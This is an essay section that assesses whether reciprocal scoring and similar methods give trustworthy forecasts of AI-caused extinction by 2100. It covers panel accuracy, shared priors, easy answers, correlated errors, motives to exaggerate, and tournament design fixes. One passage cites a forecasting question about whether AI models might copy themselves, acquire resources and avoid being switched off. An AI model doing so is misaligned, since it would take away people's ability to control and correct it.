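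## Do the schemes' assumptions hold for extinction questions?

The answers to the tournament's 2030 questions will not settle whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Estimates from reciprocal scoring and similar methods are only as reliable as the assumptions they rest on. The methods assume that the reference panel is roughly right, that people share a prior, that no easy answer scores as well as a researched one, that forecasters make independent mistakes, and that they care more about their score than about the effect of the published number.

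### Whether the panel tracks the truth

The case for trusting a panel of superforecasters rests on their record. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals over four years and more than 400 questions. The rivals included an official control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

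The article answers Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his colleagues, who had accused the programme of pretending to measure extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues reply that it never tried to. Its sponsors chose events that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely, because nearly everyone gets the easier questions right. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody had tested superforecasters' methods on extreme risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

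Testing this would take many questions. Suppose superforecasters give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no events is 37% if the superforecasters are right and 90% if the true figure is 0.1%, so the result favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. With 300 events the ratio would be 15 to 1, but these would still be events like coups and earthquakes, which, unlike human extinction, have happened before.

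Long time horizons are a separate problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock assume that accuracy is multiplied by *d* raised to the square root of the number of years ahead. They guess that *d* is 0.75 under ordinary scoring and 0.9 under reciprocal scoring. A forecast 50 years ahead would then keep 13% of its short-run accuracy under ordinary scoring and 47% under reciprocal scoring. They reason that people who wait decades for feedback drift into grand theories, while people who get it within days stay careful. But the quick feedback is about the other team's forecasts, so it cannot show that both teams are wrong. They also advise policy-makers to be wary of very long-run forecasts of either kind.

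### Matching different panels

Suppose a forecaster believes AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Under the original form of reciprocal scoring, her best report is about 0.38% if she expects the panel to resemble the tournament's superforecasters, and 3% if she expects it to resemble the AI experts. Either way, her report reflects the panel's reputation rather than her own view. Concealing the panel's make-up would not help. If she thought the two panels equally likely, her best report under squared distance would be 1.7%, which matches neither her own estimate nor that of either panel.

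The table shows how much she would lose for various reports. Under the squared rule, she starts with $1,000 and loses $1,000 times the squared distance between her report and the panel's median. The logarithmic rule uses the median in place of the outcome, and is scaled so that she loses $10 under either rule for reporting 40% when the median is 50%.

| Her report | Squared rule, panel at 0.38% | Squared rule, panel at 3% | Logarithmic rule, panel at 0.38% | Logarithmic rule, panel at 3% |
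|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.01 | $0.90 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.38% | $0 | $0.69 | $0 | $17.70 |
| 1% | $0.04 | $0.40 | $1.25 | $6.45 |
| 3% | $0.69 | $0 | $9.16 | $0 |
| 5% | $2.13 | $0.40 | $18.38 | $2.39 |

Her best report is 0.38% with the more sceptical panel and 3% with the other, yet on the squared scale, giving one panel the best report for the other loses her only 0.0007, or 69 cents. She therefore has little reason to find out which panel she faces, or to do any research. She also has little reason to hide her view, since reporting her true 5% to the more sceptical panel costs her only $2.13. The logarithmic rule strengthens both the incentive to do research and the incentive to hide her view. She gains more by telling 0.38% from 3%, but reporting her true 5% to the more sceptical panel costs her $18.38.

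### Whether people share a prior

The truth serum and self-resolving markets assume a common prior. Reciprocal scoring makes the stronger assumption that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same answer.

Superforecasters and experts could share a common prior and still disagree, because they have different information. AI researchers know more about AI systems, and superforecasters know more about how often alarming predictions come true. Neither group could pass on everything it knew in written comments. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight is enough to move someone from 0.38% to 3%.

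Four months of discussion should still have brought the worried and sceptical groups closer, but it hardly did. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger describes four explanations that the follow-up study was designed to test. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might disagree about the next few years, or about the more distant future. Or they might see the world differently, for instance in how fragile it is and how well regulators usually respond to danger. Karger thinks the study counts against poor engagement and short-run disagreement, and supports the other two explanations.

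A person's general view of how fragile the world is comes close to being a prior. Moving someone from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried group's 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If both groups had started from the same prior, their evidence would still have to differ by that factor after they had spent 50 to 100 hours explaining it to each other, which is hard to believe. But the organisers recruited these people because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel would be less divided.

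One of the study's test questions shows how little new evidence might help. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that such models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold rise would still leave them at a twentieth of the worried group's starting estimate.

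Strong proponents of AI risk also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on meta-predictions. Suppose 30% of a panel think the risk is at least 1%, and the other 70% predict that a quarter of the panel will say so. If the worried 30% predict 35%, the average prediction is 28% and "yes" is surprisingly popular. If they predict 60%, the average is 35.5% and "no" is surprisingly popular, though nobody has changed their mind about the risk. The worried group's information score under the truth serum falls from 0.08 to −0.08.

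### Answers that cost nothing

All these schemes have to pay more for research than for an obvious answer that everyone can give without it. Extinction questions have at least three such answers: zero, 1% and the latest published median. Under the squared rule, a forecaster scored against a panel forecast of 0.38% loses one cent by answering zero and four cents by answering 1%.

Reciprocal scoring also works only if forecasters cannot guess the other team's leanings in advance. That was plausible in 2022 because, as Karger told Rodriguez, nobody had asked superforecasters about extinction before. It is no longer plausible, because the results were published and anyone who joins a new tournament can look up the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

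Copying an old median is an imperfect shortcut. Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since. To predict a new panel's median, a forecaster has to work out how the news has changed people's minds, which takes some of the same research as judging the risk. But the payment for that work is tiny. If the median has moved from 0.38% to 1%, someone who copies the old figure loses four cents under the squared rule and $1.71 under the logarithmic rule.

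The 2022 results show faint signs of easy answers. Superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and causes outside human control add up to about 0.47%. Medians need not add up, and forecasters may have had other dangers in mind, but 1% is also a round number that a tired forecaster would be likely to enter. The organisers' background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%, so they did not simply copy the list, though it may have influenced some of them. The results cannot distinguish that influence from honest agreement with earlier researchers.

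### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging does not cancel the errors that forecasters share. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

times the variance of one forecaster's error. With 80 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.31, so the panel is about as accurate as three people whose errors are independent.

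Some of the errors in the tournament were clearly independent, because the median forecast beat a typical participant by about one standard deviation on the questions that have resolved. The remaining errors tended to point the same way among experts and superforecasters. For example, both groups underestimated AI progress on three tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI models reached. Experts gave 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3% on MATH (competition problems), 25% and 7.2% on MMLU (general knowledge), and 43.5% and 20.1% on QuALITY (reading long passages).

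When experts forecast the price of a kilogram of hydrogen, one who gave her own group's figure as her prediction of the other group's would have been $1 out, but the same figure was $4 out as a forecast of the price. A payment for agreement would have depended only on the $1 error.

Forecasters can also share an error that comes from the way the organiser asks the question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When a follow-up survey asked the same group to fill in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance", the median fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 15 million. The estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a similar factor, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

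Besides changing the format, the follow-up showed respondents ten examples of probabilities before they answered, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. These examples may have lowered answers as much as the odds format did. A reader commenting on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with examples of tiny probabilities and odds with examples of everyday ones.

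A member of the Institute's staff, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If the format shifted the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of ten instead of 750,000, the shift would still be larger than the gap between their estimate and the experts'. Reciprocal scoring could not reveal this, because two teams that both answer in percentages would shift their estimates together and win the same prizes whichever figure was nearer the truth.

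People in the same community can share errors too. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long worried about extinction. The organisers had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Members of such a community read the same books, which could raise all their estimates at once. But people who study extinction often meet others who worry about it, so attendance may just reflect the experts' knowledge of the subject.

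The forecasts for nuclear war are evidence against simple copying. In *The Precipice*, which many in that community have read, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction at about 0.5%, even though extinction is a narrower event. On AI, the published estimates were mostly high and so were the experts', which would be expected whether the experts had followed their community or judged the evidence for themselves.

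### Motives to sway the published number

The proofs assume that participants want the highest score. That is reasonable when the question is how many coins landed heads, but an estimate of extinction risk can affect laws and budgets, and some forecasters may care about that far more than about a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suppose that policy-makers will ignore a risk below a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% and wants governments to act then has a reason to report 2%. One who fears heavy regulation of a useful technology has a reason to report 0.01%.

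No realistic prize can outweigh a forecaster's motive to exaggerate in the hope of reducing the risk of extinction. If she thinks that a higher published figure would cut that risk by one in a million, she can expect exaggerating to save 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, and it would cost her a few dollars in prize money.

But exaggerating has little effect on a median. Most people who want to raise the panel's estimate already hold estimates above the median. If one of them says 50% instead of 10%, the median stays the same, while the mean of an 80-person panel rises by half a percentage point. An advocate can shift the median more by joining the panel and bringing like-minded colleagues.

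Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock predict that people who think a catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overstate the risk, to deny doing so, and to favour scoring rules that punish underestimates more than overestimates. Only their opinions about scoring rules would help reveal exaggeration, since someone who honestly believed the risk was high would also deny overstating it.

The tournament offers one better clue about whether the strong proponents of AI risk were sincere. They gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, which nobody can check in time. A cunning exaggerator would have done the same, but she would also have predicted other people's forecasts accurately, because errors in those predictions cost her money. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that they overestimated other people's forecasts, which suggests that most of the proponents were sincere.

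Concern for reputation can distort forecasts even when the forecaster has no wish to change policy. Someone who forecasts next year's election protects her reputation by being right. If she estimates the probability of extinction by 2100, colleagues can judge her only by how sensible her number looks, so concern for her reputation, like the prize, gives her a reason to stay near the group's median.

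### What an organiser can change

*Collecting beliefs and predictions separately*, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call "shadowing", removes most of the pressure to herd. But as in the 2022 tournament, the payment gives forecasters no reason to refine their own estimates. Exaggerating also no longer reduces a forecaster's payment, whereas in the original scheme a forecaster who reports 5% when the panel is at 0.38% loses at least $2.13.

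*Logarithmic scoring* can remedy easy answers and weak incentives at small probabilities. Applying it only to forecasters' predictions of the panel's median avoids the $18.38 charge for honest disagreement. The organiser has to set a lowest permitted answer, because a forecaster who enters zero can lose an unlimited amount, but that minimum may itself become an easy answer. If it is 0.01%, people who believe the risk is one in a billion will enter 0.01%.

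*Panels of different make-up* reduce dependence on one group's reputation and blind spots. An organiser could recruit separate panels of superforecasters, specialists in each risk, and capable people from unrelated fields, and publish each panel's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose comparing teams picked for skill, with a minimum of diversity, and teams picked for diversity, with a minimum of skill. They expect the skilled teams to forecast better, and think the diverse ones may be better at writing questions and explanations. If the panels' medians differ eightfold, a policy-maker learns that the choice of panel matters a great deal, but not which panel to believe. If the medians agree, the panels may still share an error caused by the question's wording or format.

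An organiser can look for that error by giving randomly chosen halves of each panel different formats. A large gap between the halves would show that neither number can be trusted much. Mixing the formats within a reciprocal pair would be a mistake, because forecasters would earn money by guessing how the format affects people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest practice with probabilities below 1%, checks for contradictions, and diagrams that split an unlikely event into steps. A forecaster might estimate the chance of a world war and then the chance that such a war would kill everyone. These steps involve larger probabilities, which people handle better. The checks for contradictions can catch someone who gives extinction from any cause a lower chance than extinction from pandemics alone.

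*Asking each camp to predict the other* suits questions on which people have no common prior, because no forecaster has to expect her opponents to agree with her. It also stops forecasters from scoring well just by knowing their own social circle. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a version for a dispute over whether to publish dangerous research. Each faction predicts what the other expects a hypothetical ideal panel of truth-seeking scientists to conclude. The organiser then works out how much each faction's estimate would have to change before it supported a different policy. For example, a faction that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 might change its position at 10 in 1,000. The answers show where the factions disagree and how well each understands the other, but they do not give a single probability of extinction.

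*Hiding the medians* prevents copying within a tournament. Participants would forecast alone first, then read each other's arguments without the numbers. But forecasters dislike long spells of solitary work, and large teams that share everything are the main safeguard against losing private knowledge. Participants can also sometimes infer a forecast from the argument for it. Hiding the medians doesn't stop people from copying one that is already public. Asking about 2090 instead of 2100 would remove the exact figure to copy, but anyone could adjust the 2100 median in a few seconds.

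None of these changes deals with people who join to influence the forecast. Instead of accepting volunteers, an organiser could draw names at random from a list of qualified researchers and pay enough that most of those drawn agree to take part. That would be expensive, since even among the volunteers of 2022, half of the experts dropped out.
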